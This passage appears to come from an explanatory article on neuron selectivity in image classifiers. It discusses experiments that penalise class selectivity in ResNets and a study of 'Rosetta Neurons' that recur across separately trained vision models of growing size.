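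In a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a moderate penalty on selectivity lowered the average index from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.57 to 53.60 per cent. A stronger penalty lowered the index to 0.12, and accuracy returned to about its original level. Accuracy got clearly worse only when the index fell below about 0.10. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 had no effect on accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only 2 percentage points.

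Even the smallest reward for selectivity lowered accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, and the strongest reduced it to about 25 per cent. When selectivity in single units was penalized, the network could in principle have kept it by spreading it over mixtures of units. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective mixtures and found that these had also become less selective, except in the last two convolutional layers, where they changed little. The results are therefore less conclusive about the features closest to the readout.

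These experiments count against the idea that a good classifier needs units devoted to single classes. They say much less about units that sort groups, because the class-mean index is low for such units anyway. If a binary unit fires for all images of k out of K classes and for no others, its index is

(K − k) / (K + k − 2)

Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes. A unit that fires for 97 of them has an index of 0.35 and carries almost exactly 1 bit about the class. A unit that fires for 128 of them has an index of 0.22 and still carries 0.94 bits. Lowering the index by as much as Leavitt and Morcos did might therefore remove very little of such a unit's information. Swapping the second unit's zeros and ones would raise its index to 0.47 without changing the information available to the readout.

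The near-zero selectivity on CIFAR-10 is harder to reconcile with clean binary units. A unit that outputs 0 for some of the ten classes and a fixed positive value for the rest has a selectivity index of at least 1/17, or about 0.06, while the network's average was about 0.01. But a ReLU unit can also separate classes without outputting 0 for any of them. A unit that outputs 1.1 for some classes and 1.0 for the rest separates the two groups perfectly and has an index below 0.05, so a low index doesn't prove that the groups have disappeared.

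### Selectivity in larger networks

Findings from AlexNet and the small ResNets may not apply to current networks. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, studied vision models with about 80 million to 5 billion parameters. They looked for "Rosetta Neurons", units that respond alike in separately trained networks. Two units from different networks count as a match if each is the other's closest counterpart, judged by the correlation of their outputs on the same images.

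The number of matches followed a power law,

number of Rosetta Neurons = c · xᵅ

where x is the number of units in the network, c is a constant and the exponent α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a network with ten times as many units has about four times as many Rosetta Neurons, so their share of all units falls to 40 per cent of what it was. Networks with random weights showed no such trend.

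To compare selectivity, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the 20 images that activated each unit most strongly and asked whether they showed a single coherent feature. In OpenCLIP, a family of networks that learn to match images with text, the share of Rosetta Neurons that passed this test rose with network size, while the share of other units that passed fell. Larger networks thus seem to contain more units that are easy to describe, but the number that are not seems to grow even faster.

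Dravid and colleagues explain this with a mathematical model in which a network has more features to represent than units, and some features reduce the error more than others. Each of the most useful features has a unit largely to itself, and the rest share units in mixtures that differ from network to network. If usefulness falls with rank r in proportion to r^(−β), the number of well-separated features grows as the number of units to the power 1/β. The observed exponents correspond to β between about 1.4 and 2.

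The test of selectivity has the same weakness as precision over the top 60, so a Rosetta Neuron for monarchs could pass it and still fail to respond to most monarchs. The units also come from inside transformers rather than from a feature layer, and they aren't binary. Dravid and colleagues report that removing the whole Rosetta population sharply degrades performance. The population therefore matters, but because of redundancy, this result doesn't show how much the network depends on any one unit.
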